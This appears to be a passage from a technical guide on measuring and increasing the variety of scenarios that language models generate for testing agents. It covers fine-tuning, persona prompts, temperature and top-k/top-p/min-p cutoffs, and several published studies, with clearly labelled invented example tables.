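|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Selected answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
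| Noise, randomly chosen answers | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Selected answers and noise (PRISM) | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| GEM, a fine-tuning objective that protects variety | 42.3 | 44.6 |

Selecting varied answers produced nearly all of the gain in diversity. Adding noise to the selected answers raised diversity by only 1.3 points but quality by 9.2, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gains were 1.2 and 4.5. A developer who can fine-tune a generator but can't alter its embeddings might therefore get much of the variety from the selected answers alone, at lower quality. Verbalized sampling, which only changes the prompt, reached a diversity of 42.1, though its quality was 42.3.

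Springer and colleagues' annotation-anchored training starts earlier, by placing a short list of topic, field, actions and named entities before each pretraining document. Fine-tuning examples have such lists too, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it keeps the wide range of subjects it learned in pretraining. When it answers a prompt, it first writes a list and then a text that matches it.

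On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. The team also reports a better trade-off between diversity and quality than ordinary fine-tuning. But the method requires annotating the documents and pretraining a model on them, which is impractical for almost anyone who only wants a scenario generator. An easier approximation would be to have an existing base model write the lists and the usual generator write the scenarios.

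### Fine-tuning on human examples, and too much variety

Ordinary fine-tuning can also increase variety if the examples are varied enough. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models (2 to 4 billion parameters) on people's answers to the three opinion surveys. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

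Fine-tuning on smaller datasets sometimes reduced variety. One model started close to the human level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. Chance variation in small samples helps explain this. Suppose people split 50:50 between two answers, so two of them agree half the time. One fine-tuning run might learn a 70:30 split and another a 30:70 split. The splits average 50:50, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, a ratio of 1.16.

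A model can also be too varied. If people split 90:10 and the model splits 60:40, the ratio is 0.63. Two of the four models started out too varied on the programming problems, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. This agrees with the results of Springer and colleagues if fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its examples, whether that is higher or lower than the model's own.

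Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the collision probability C:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The guarantee is loose unless the fit is very good. With a divergence of 0.01, C can still be off by 0.1. If the target is 0.2, as for five equally common disturbances, the ratio of C to the target could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

A generator can have a ratio of 1 and still write the wrong scenarios. The ratio would be 1 even if the generator wrote about breakdowns as often as shortages occur in the real market, and about shortages as often as breakdowns occur. Too much variety is also easy to mistake for success, because it raises the Vendi score.

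The figure of 3,000 examples probably doesn't apply to scenarios, since a survey answer is a single choice and a scenario contains dozens. Few developers have thousands of scenarios written by people. Those who do could take most of their tests from that collection and use a generator only for the cells it leaves empty.

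## Seeding prompts with personas

Persona seeding changes only the prompt, so a developer can use it with any generator, including a closed one. For each scenario, a program draws a new character description, such as "a harbour inspector who checks grain for mould", puts it in the prompt and asks for a scenario from that character's standpoint. Developers hope the inspector's standpoint will lead the generator to problems it wouldn't otherwise write about.

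A persona can be the imagined author of a scenario or an agent inside it. An author persona can change the situation itself. With the inspector as author, for example, the generator might write about a seller who hides damp grain under a dry layer. Making the inspector an agent only adds a participant with that background to the market. This usually leaves the situation as it was and changes how someone behaves during the run, provided the model acts on the description. *MatrAIx* (2026), which places persona agents in surveys, chatbots, websites and apps, reports that agents showed the assigned behaviour, or correctly suppressed it, in 91.5% of 400 controlled trials.

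### Persona Hub

Large-scale persona seeding began with Persona Hub, a collection of one billion personas that Ge, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). A generator needs many different prompts to write varied texts, and adding a persona is an easy way to vary a prompt. The team used the personas to produce maths problems, instructions, game characters and software tools.

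The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation* describes the two methods used to build the collection. In "text-to-persona", a model reads a web page and describes a person to match it. In "persona-to-persona", it creates new personas related to existing ones, so it might use the harbour inspector to create a ship's captain. An open-source version by CAMEL-AI, *camel.personas.persona hub*, also removes similar personas, with a default similarity threshold of 0.85.

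Ge and colleagues claim that the collection can reach almost every perspective a language model contains. But different personas among the billion may still produce similar scenarios, and later studies have measured how much variety personas add.

### Short and detailed personas

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tests whether personas make answers more varied, and whether detailed personas do so better than short ones. The researchers used 100 creative writing prompts and 100 detailed personas from Persona Hub. They made the short personas by cutting each detailed one to its first clause, so that a PR manager with a list of specialities became "a PR manager".

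They used five measures:

- compression ratio, which is higher when a compression program can shrink the texts more because they repeat themselves
- the same ratio for the sequence of parts of speech
- n-gram diversity, which rewards distinct words and word sequences
- self-repetition, which counts long word sequences that recur across texts
- a homogenization score based on BERTScore

The table shows three of them. Lower values mean more variety in every column.

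| Model and prompt | Compression ratio | Self-repetition | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, short persona | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, detailed persona | 2.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no persona | 2.77 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short persona | 2.71 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.50 | 0.58 |

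DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) improved on all four measures of wording. Llama's results were mixed, and its self-repetition got worse. Neither model improved on the homogenization score, the only one of the five measures meant to capture meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase the variety of wording only in larger models, and that adding detail to the personas makes no noticeable difference.

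These scores only partly answer an auditor's question, because each one covers answers to 100 different prompts, which would vary even without personas. An auditor usually has many scenarios from one brief. The paper's result on prompt length is more directly useful. DeepSeek's answers for the short and detailed personas tended to be more alike when the prompt was longer (a rank correlation of 0.36), which the team attributes to detailed instructions overriding the persona. A scenario brief that lists the fields, the market rules and the limits of the simulator is also a long prompt, so it may weaken the effect of personas in the same way.

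In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated each request, collecting 50 answers from Gemma-4-31B to each of a set of open-ended questions. The average cosine similarity was 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with personas drawn at random from a subset of Persona Hub, and 0.798 with personas evolved to lie far apart in embedding space. The Vendi score rose from 1.39 to 2.17 and then 2.81. Personas can therefore add variety when the request stays the same, and the choice of personas matters. When the task was to think of unusual uses for an object, a prompt written to encourage creativity produced about twice as much variety as the evolved personas, but the ideas were less useful.

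### Evolving the code that writes the personas

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, use evolutionary search to improve the program that writes a population of personas. A user supplies a context, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and the program returns a population to suit it. The search works as follows:

1. A model turns a context into a questionnaire with two or three axes. For a future in which AI replaces office workers, the axes are how much threat and how much opportunity people see.
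2. The program decides where each of 25 personas lies on the axes, then expands each position into a full description.
3. A model answers the questionnaire in the role of each persona. The average answer on each axis turns the persona into a point in a space.
4. Six measures score how well the points fill that space.
5. A search system called AlphaEvolve has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the program's code and prompts, keeps the best versions, and repeats this for 500 iterations.

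| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Most random points in the space have a persona nearby |
| Convex hull volume | The smallest convex shape around all the personas is large |
| Minimum pairwise distance | No two personas are nearly identical |
| Average pairwise distance | The personas are far apart on average |
| Dispersion | The largest empty region is small |
| KL divergence | The personas are spread almost evenly |

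The team uses several measures because a program can exploit any one of them. For example, a few extreme personas can produce a large hull even if the middle of the space is empty.

They ran the search on 40 questionnaires and kept ten for the final test, including one about the Salem witch trials and one about anxiety during the Cold War. The results on those ten were:

| Source of personas | Coverage | Hull volume | Average distance |
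|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.72 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US demographic statistics | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.56 |
| A program that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity | 0.65 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| The standard generator of the simulation library Concordia | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.48 |
| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The evolved program also had the best dispersion and KL divergence on these questionnaires. Its lead over Nemotron is less certain than it looks in the table, because Nemotron's average distance fell from 2.56 to 0.90 when the team repeated the test with 100 personas per context. The average distance between randomly drawn personas shouldn't depend on the sample size, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

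The evolved personas also resembled real people more closely. Their answers to a personality questionnaire covered 63% of the range found among 1,000 people, compared with 52% for Nemotron, and nearly all of them fell within the human range.

But the questionnaire scores partly measure how well a model follows numbers in the persona description. One published description includes the persona's threat score, 0.91, and the questionnaire then measures how threatened the persona feels. A test using free conversation is more informative for scenario sets. In that test, the baseline personas stayed polite and cooperative after a simulated car crash, while some evolved ones lost their tempers. The evolved program also scored better on embedding measures, although Paglieri and colleagues warn that such measures do not reliably separate differences in meaning from differences in style.

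This is good evidence for using evolved personas as agents. They could supply the market with impatient, trusting and suspicious traders, who might expose different weaknesses in the agent under test. The evidence for author personas is much weaker, because every conversation in that test was about the same kind of crash. None of the experiments tested whether a wider range of personalities leads a generator to write a scenario with a trading halt.

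### Personas that write harmful comments

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used personas to build a test set for filters that detect harmful online comments. Each persona has an identity, including a biography and favourite forums, and a harmful strategy, such as shocking people with a sensitive topic. A model then writes a comment in a real Reddit thread as that persona. Three models each generated 3,000 comments.

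The average cosine distance between the generated comments was 0.920. Eight existing benchmarks ranged from 0.599 to 0.932, so the generated set was about as spread out as the most varied of them. The generated comments also covered a larger area than any benchmark on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the embeddings. That is weak evidence, because t-SNE distorts distances and a few outlying comments can enlarge the area. Neither comparison isolates the effect of personas, because neither includes comments generated without them, and replying to many different threads would spread the comments out anyway.

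The team did compare comments with and without personas using other measures. With personas, GPT-4o's vocabulary grew from 4,707 to 6,902 words, and the comments were spread more evenly over types of harm. Some of that evenness came from the program assigning six strategies at random. In a second setting, with four categories of abuse, GPT-4o used 152 different words without personas and 2,152 with them. Lee and colleagues describe the version without personas as prone to refusals, so much of this gain probably came from comments replacing refusals.

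The comparison most relevant to an auditor used 100 comments on each of three threads. Without personas, the comments on a thread clustered tightly on the map. Adding either the identity or the strategy spread them out. This result again relies on t-SNE, but it suggests a useful change to author personas. A strategy affects what happens, so a developer could give the harbour inspector a scheme or a grievance as well as a biography.

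### The same shortage under different names

Persona seeding fails mainly when it changes the names, jobs and tone but not the situation. Asked to write as a retired sea captain, a nurse and a game designer, a generator might produce three scenarios in which a trading agent's grain delivery is late and an unlicensed seller offers to make up the shortfall. The captain's version mentions tides and the nurse's mentions bandages, but the agent faces the same choice in all three.

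*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this effect deliberately, restating benchmark questions in different writing styles to test whether a model's performance depends on style. In a scenario set, the same effect can make repetition harder to detect with embedding measures. Personas may also fail to fill the gaps in a set. In the REGATTA study of regulated industries, the suites written from a matrix of personas missed the same 22 requirements as all the other suites.

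An auditor can check for this failure with a persona-removal test:

1. Choose 20 personas and generate ten scenarios with each, in separate calls. Generate another 200 from the same brief without a persona.
2. Have a model rewrite all 400 scenarios in one plain style, replacing names with roles such as "seller" and deleting biographical details. Keep any fact that affects what the agent should do, such as an inspector's power to close the market. Check a sample by hand.
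3. Before and after the rewriting, calculate the average distance W between scenarios from the same persona and the average distance B between scenarios from different personas. Calculate the average distance within the set without personas too.
4. Compare B with W, and both with the set without personas.

The set without personas needs the same rewriting because putting texts into a plain style makes them more alike. Moon and colleagues measure separation as the difference B − W. In their experiment with open-ended questions, it was 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. They calculated both values from the unedited answers, so differences in tone may account for part of the separation.

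For the market, the test might give these invented results:

| Average distance (invented data) | Original text | Persona details removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona (W) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Different personas (B) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Separation (B − W) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| No persona | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Nearly all the variety the personas added was in the details. In the original text, the average over all pairs is 0.37 with personas and 0.20 without. Once the details are removed, the averages are 0.20 and 0.18. To test whether the remaining separation of 0.01 is more than chance, the auditor can shuffle the persona labels among the 200 scenarios 1,000 times and recalculate the separation each time.

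Other results would call for different decisions. These are also invented, and all come from rewritten scenarios:

| Same persona | Different personas | No persona | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Personas change only the surface | Stop using them |
| 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.18 | Each persona has its own favourite situation | Use many personas, with one scenario each |
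| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 | Any persona loosens the generator | Use a few personas, with many scenarios each |

The last row shows why separation alone isn't enough. Separation there is only 0.01, as in the first row, but the personas have greatly increased the variety of the set.

Some evidence supports the pattern in the middle row. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personas increased the diversity of ideas across simulated participants, but ordinary personas, unlike creative ones, also made each participant's own ideas more fixed. In an extreme case, GPT-4o often gave the same survey answer in all 50 calls with the same persona.

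Because embeddings can miss a change from "permit" to "forbid", the auditor should also count disturbances and compare decisive facts. If 70% of the scenarios without personas and 68% of those with them are about shortages, the personas have hardly changed what the generator writes about.

Agent personas need a different version of the test, because deleting a trader's personality from the text would remove what the developer wanted to vary. The auditor can instead run one scenario several times with each persona and compare the records of who traded what. If runs with different personas differ no more than repeated runs with one persona, the personas have no measurable effect on the market.

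### Stereotypes and personas written by a narrow model

A persona defined by age, sex or ethnicity may lead the generator to write a stereotype. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) measured this in the self-descriptions models write for demographic personas, by counting words that distinguished one group's descriptions from another's. Prompts that conveyed the group through a name, or that used an interview format, produced the fewest such words and generally more varied descriptions.

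In the market, a stereotype could link a kind of disturbance to a kind of person. If the generator makes most of its fraudsters foreign, a developer can't tell whether the agent is reacting to the fraud or to the seller's origin. An auditor can check for this link by changing only the name in a persona, generating 50 scenarios with each version, and comparing how often each disturbance appears.

If a language model also writes the personas, its own narrowness can carry over to the scenarios. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. They sampled age, sex, race and state from US census data, then had the models add increasing amounts of detail. Models voted as these personas in simulated presidential elections. The personas with only census data gave the most realistic results. As the models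 added detail, the votes shifted to the left. In one simulation of the 2024 election with the most detailed personas, every state voted Democratic.

*DeepPersona* (2025), by contrast, argues that synthetic personas are too shallow, and reports that its deeper ones came 17% closer to real personality data than ordinary simulated citizens did. Adding detail may therefore help or hurt realism, depending on how a model produces it. For author personas, Kambhatla and colleagues' results suggest that a short description is enough.

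Even carefully optimized personas can repeat familiar patterns. Paglieri and colleagues illustrate their best overall program with a former electrician named Elias, a name that many generated stories also give to a lighthouse keeper. One example is weak evidence, but an auditor can easily check for repetition by counting the names and jobs in a persona list before using it.

Basing personas on real people also helps. *Synthia* (2025) builds them from social media posts to reduce the inconsistencies and demographic bias of purely synthetic ones. For the market, a developer could take the occupations from a register of licensed traders and the grievances from complaint records. The removal test would then show whether those grievances affected the scenarios.

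## Changing temperature and token cutoffs

Unlike personas, temperature and token cutoffs change how the software draws each token without changing the prompt. Developers often try them first when scenarios come out alike, because adjusting them takes only one line of code.

### The temperature formula

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software then turns the logits z into probabilities, using the temperature T:

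pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent form, which raises each token's ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the most probable token gets all the probability, and as T grows, all tokens become equally likely.

Suppose the next token decides the disturbance in a market scenario, and at temperature 1 the model gives a shortage 98% probability and a trading halt, which is equally valid, 2%. The gap between their logits is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T, and a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. This requires a temperature of about 4.6, but many services allow no more than 2.

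A higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense. Suppose 10,000 such tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally, and the two valid continuations split the rest 98 to 2:

| Temperature | Trading halts, share of valid draws | Nonsense, share of all draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 13% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 30% | 99.5% |

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

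Developers therefore often combine temperature with a cutoff, which removes the least probable tokens before the draw. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's.

The software then rescales the remaining probabilities. In this invented example, the text so far is "The trouble starts when the":

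| Next token | Probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seller | 55% | 71% | 60% | 56% |
| buyer | 22% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| storm | 14% | – | 15% | 14% |
| the | 5% | – | – | 5% |
| regulator | 3% | – | – | 3% |
| of | 1% | – | – | – |

Min-p keeps fewer candidate words when one is much more probable than the rest. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows in which the next word should be "light". At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98% to 34%. Top-p still admits words such as "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". In a fight scene with many plausible next words, both rules keep a wide choice.

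The result can also depend on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cutoff. If the temperature comes first, raising it lets more tokens through top-p and min-p. If the cutoff comes first, the temperature changes only the relative probabilities of the tokens already kept. An auditor should record the order along with the settings.

In the example with 98 and 2%, top-k with k = 2 would remove all the nonsense, and a temperature of 4.6 would then give 70 and 30%. This works only because both valid tokens rank above all the others and the developer knows there are two.

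### Order and shape calibration

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested how far real models are from this ideal. They define validity as the total probability a model gives to valid responses. Diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by the actual number |V|:

diversity = exp(H) / |V|

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the model's distribution over the valid responses alone. With two valid responses, diversity is 0.55 if their probabilities are 98% and 2%, and 0.92 if they are 70% and 30%. The definition treats all valid responses as equally desirable, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants scenarios to match the real market's mix of disturbances.

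A model's next-token distribution can fail in two ways:

- Order calibration requires every valid token to be at least as probable as every invalid one. The invented table violates this because "the" ranks above "regulator". No cutoff on the ranked list can keep "regulator" and drop "the".
- Shape calibration requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid continuations that begin with it. Real models put far too much probability on a few valid tokens, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones.

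The team used 14 language models, though not every model in every test. To check whether models rank tokens that lead to good text above tokens that lead to bad text, they forced a model to use a particular token, let it complete the text by always taking the most probable next token, and had a judge model score the result. In a story that began with "In", the token ranked 42,273rd led to a good story ("In cartoons, the sky is always blue"), while the token ranked 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did". The judge agreed with humans on whether a text was valid in 81% of cases, so some of the apparent ranking errors may be judging errors.

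Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, cutoffs at which 80% of the retained tokens were valid still removed most of the valid continuations, and the fraction removed did not fall steadily with model size.

The team then measured what an ideal filter would gain. This filter limited the first two tokens to those the judge had marked as valid, and generation then continued normally. The other methods used whichever temperature and cutoff gave the most diversity with at least 80% validity.

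| Method | Mean pairwise embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Ideal filter | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Temperature alone | 0.25 |

The reported spreads are large (0.11 to 0.15), so the ranking of the ordinary rules is uncertain. The ideal filter also chose uniformly among 1,000 valid first tokens, so some of its lead may come from a flatter distribution rather than a better order.

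Two simpler tasks separate the problems, because every valid answer is known. In one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. A special cutoff, given only the number of valid tokens at each step, achieved perfect validity and diversity. This means the valid tokens all ranked above the invalid ones, and the ordinary rules fell short because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. The other task was to generate random digits. When the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, even the special cutoff fell short, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

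### How losses compound with length

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that small ordering errors add up over a long text. Their theorem covers a rule that draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Precision is the probability that the finished text is valid, and recall is the share of all valid texts that the rule can still produce. Each is the product of the corresponding figures for the individual steps, so its negative logarithm, the "loss", is the sum of the losses at each step.

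Call a step hard if every cutoff with a precision loss of at most η has a recall loss of at least ρ. If a text has at least m hard steps and the overall precision is at least 1 − δ, then

recall ≤ exp(−ρ (m − B/η)), where B = −ln(1 − δ)

and the inner bracket counts as 0 if it is negative. B is the total precision loss the text can afford. Suppose a developer wants 90% validity, so B is 0.105, and η is 0.02. At most five steps can have a precision loss above 0.02, because six would exceed the total. If there are 30 hard steps and each of the other 25 loses at least a tenth of the valid continuations, the rule can reach at most 0.9²⁵, or 7%, of the valid texts. With 100 hard steps, it can reach about 0.005%.

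The theorem covers top-k, top-p, min-p and any other rule that keeps only the highest-ranked tokens, even one that picks a new cutoff at every step using the model's full distribution. These rules can't keep a valid token without also keeping every invalid token ranked above it. A rule that could choose tokens individually would have no hard steps, since it could keep exactly the valid ones, but it would need some signal of validity other than rank.

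The theorem doesn't establish how many hard steps a real scenario has. The team measured the conflict between precision and recall over only three consecutive tokens, and it worsened at each step. Real samplers also don't draw uniformly from the tokens they keep. In the invented table, one of the five tokens min-p keeps is invalid, which counts as a precision of 80%, but the sampler would draw that token only 5% of the time. Losing 93% of the valid texts need not mean losing 93% of the situations, because many texts describe the same situation in different words.

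A developer can also avoid the limit by accepting more invalid scenarios and discarding them afterwards. At 30% validity, B is 1.2, and up to 60 steps can have a precision loss above 0.02. With only 30 hard steps, the theorem then sets no limit on recall. This approach requires the developer to generate and check more scenarios.

A second theorem concerns temperature without a cutoff. It assumes that the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones and that each token is q times as probable as the one ranked just above it. If two tokens are valid, the invalid ones together get q² of the probability. Keeping that share at or below 1% requires q to be at most 0.1, so the two valid tokens split their probability no more evenly than 91% to 9%. After ten such choices there are 1,024 valid sequences, but their effective number is at most 21. Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw the same tendency when Olmo-3-7B-Instruct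 generated two, three or four random digits. Longer sequences lost more diversity at a given validity. Real distributions don't follow the assumed pattern exactly, so the figure of 21 is only an illustration.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper ranked 18th among submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. One of the main results is the accuracy of Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

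| Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p loses less accuracy than top-p at high temperatures, but both do best at a temperature of 0.7, where they are about equal. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26% at a temperature of 2 and top-p scored 6%. Min-p kept the answers readable, but its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

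The team also had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. With the looser cutoffs at a temperature of 1, min-p scored 7.74 for diversity and top-p scored 7.04. Plain sampling, with no cutoff, scored 7.66.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claims about min-p. Nguyen and colleagues had left the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data, out of the first version of their paper. They had also pooled all the conditions into one test, including one where the top-p setting was so strict that the stories barely differed. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the looser settings. Min-p did significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correction for multiple tests.

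Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study and reported that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the same data that min-p scored highest only in conditions where every sampling rule scored lower than it did elsewhere, so someone looking for the best stories would not choose those conditions.

A separate objection is that a sampling rule tried with more settings has more chances of a good score. Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K with four rules, 31 temperatures and six cutoff values per rule (plain sampling has none), then compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. After they corrected the prompt format, it did better with two of the 12 models.

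That sweep measured only accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity together in one comparison, with 20 settings for each rule. Min-p did better than top-p, but they tested only one model, and on mathematics problems, which are very different from scenario writing.

Later results mostly fit a narrower claim, that min-p helps when the temperature is high. *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that min-p and top-p performed similarly in most conditions, but in the most extreme one, Llama 3 70B scored 81% with min-p and 17% with top-p on one benchmark. The paper tested each rule at one fixed setting, so the objection about tuning still applies. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a very small model at a temperature of 1.5 had an accuracy of 9.7% with min-p and 6.6% with no cutoff. Neither result concerns diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured diversity after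 tuning each rule, and min-p came between top-k and top-p.

Schaeffer (2026) has since repeated the criticism. The choice among newer rules may matter just as little. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), people preferred one recent rule in 75 of 200 comparisons and another in 67, with 58 ties. The difference was not significant. Min-p makes sense for a developer who has another reason to use a high temperature, but there is little reason to expect it to fix a narrow scenario set.

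### Why the wording changes more than the situation

Most of the hundreds of tokens in a scenario affect only the wording. Several words are often about equally likely, so two scenarios diverge in wording within a sentence or two, even at a temperature of 1. The situation depends on far fewer choices, and a collapsed generator gives one option nearly all the probability in each. If one of two options has a 98% probability at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that probability only to 93%. The higher temperature also raises the risk of nonsense at every token. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being nonsense, only 22% of 300-token scenarios will contain none.

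An unusual token also doesn't guarantee an unusual situation, because the model can still go on to write a common one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues published 11 stories in which they forced the second token, with ranks from 1 to 42,273. Three of the stories feature a clock, and two have a character named Elara. The researchers completed each story with the most probable tokens, which probably exaggerates the repetition.

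Measurements support this. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the Olmo 3 base model's temperature, embedding distance fell by 11% and the variety of word sequences by 18%, but the measure based on contradiction and implication fell by only 3%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the top-p setting also changed, from 0.7 to 0.95, and the three measures have different scales. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models were given a cue and asked for the first word that came to mind. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, hardly varied its answers even at a temperature of 2.

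*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that diversity increased with temperature between 0.2 and 2.0. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much diversity as having it think in English at a temperature of 2.

### Running a temperature sweep

None of these experiments used test scenarios, so an auditor has to measure the effect on the generator in question:

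1. Choose about five temperatures and, if the software allows it, a few cutoff values. To compare cutoff rules, try the same number of settings for each, and vary the temperature too, because different rules work best at different temperatures.
2. Generate the same number of scenarios at each setting from the same brief, and have someone check their validity blind, as in the comparison with a base model.
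3. Count the distinct situations among the valid scenarios.
4. Plot each setting as a point, with the share of valid scenarios on one axis and the number of distinct valid scenarios on the other.
5. Generate a fresh batch at the most promising settings and count again, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) similarly compares samplers by the area under a plot of quality against diversity, and measures diversity only among correct answers. But its diversity measure counts distinct word sequences, so rewording the same scenario would raise the score. Including invalid scenarios would distort the measure even more, since incoherent text easily scores as diverse.

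Suppose the sweep gives these invented results:

| Temperature | Valid, out of 100 | Distinct situations among them | Distinct situations in 60 valid scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97 | 14 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 95 | 18 | 15 |
| 1.3 | 88 | 22 | 19 |
| 1.6 | 61 | 21 | 21 |
| 2.0 | 12 | 8 | – |

At temperature 1.3, the generator produces more valid scenarios and more distinct situations than at 1.6 or 2.0, so a developer who pays for every attempt has no reason to use the two higher settings. When equal numbers of valid scenarios are compared, as in the last column, the generator is slightly more varied at 1.6, which might matter to a developer who can reject invalid scenarios cheaply. As with personas, the auditor should also check whether the mix of disturbances has changed, because the extra situations may all be new kinds of shortage.

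### Models that don't expose these settings

Temperature and top-p sweeps are impossible with some current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both settings from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a sweep would test them without reasoning, and they may write different scenarios that way.

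In 2025, Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, documentation for a tool that connects software to many models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. With an open model, developers control the software that draws the tokens, so they can use any of these settings. Common packages such as vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers also include min-p.

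Some services accept the settings but ignore them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes this behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5 on its service. A sweep there would run without an error but produce five samples from the same distribution, so an auditor might conclude that temperature has no effect on the generator. To check, the auditor can ask for a random number between 1 and 1,000 in 50 separate calls at temperature 0, then repeat this at the highest temperature allowed. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

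## Asking for several scenarios at once and fixing their attributes in advance

When a model doesn't let developers set the temperature, they can still change the request. Developers usually ask for one scenario per call, and each call starts from the same prompt, so the model has no record of what it wrote in the others. They can instead ask for several scenarios in one call, or have a program decide in advance what each scenario must contain.

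### One scenario, a list, or a list with probabilities

| Request | Example | Calls for 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario per call | "Write a market scenario" | 100 |
| A plain list | "Write five different market scenarios" | 20 |
| A list with probabilities (verbalized sampling) | "Write five market scenarios, each with its probability" | 20 |

When a model writes a list of scenarios in one call, its input includes the scenarios already on the list, so it can avoid repeating them, but it may still repeat scenarios from other calls. If the market generator lists all five kinds of disturbance in every call, 20 calls will produce an even mix of kinds, but all 20 shortages may be about grain. Scenarios from the same call also depend on each other, so an auditor who resamples the set should draw whole lists.

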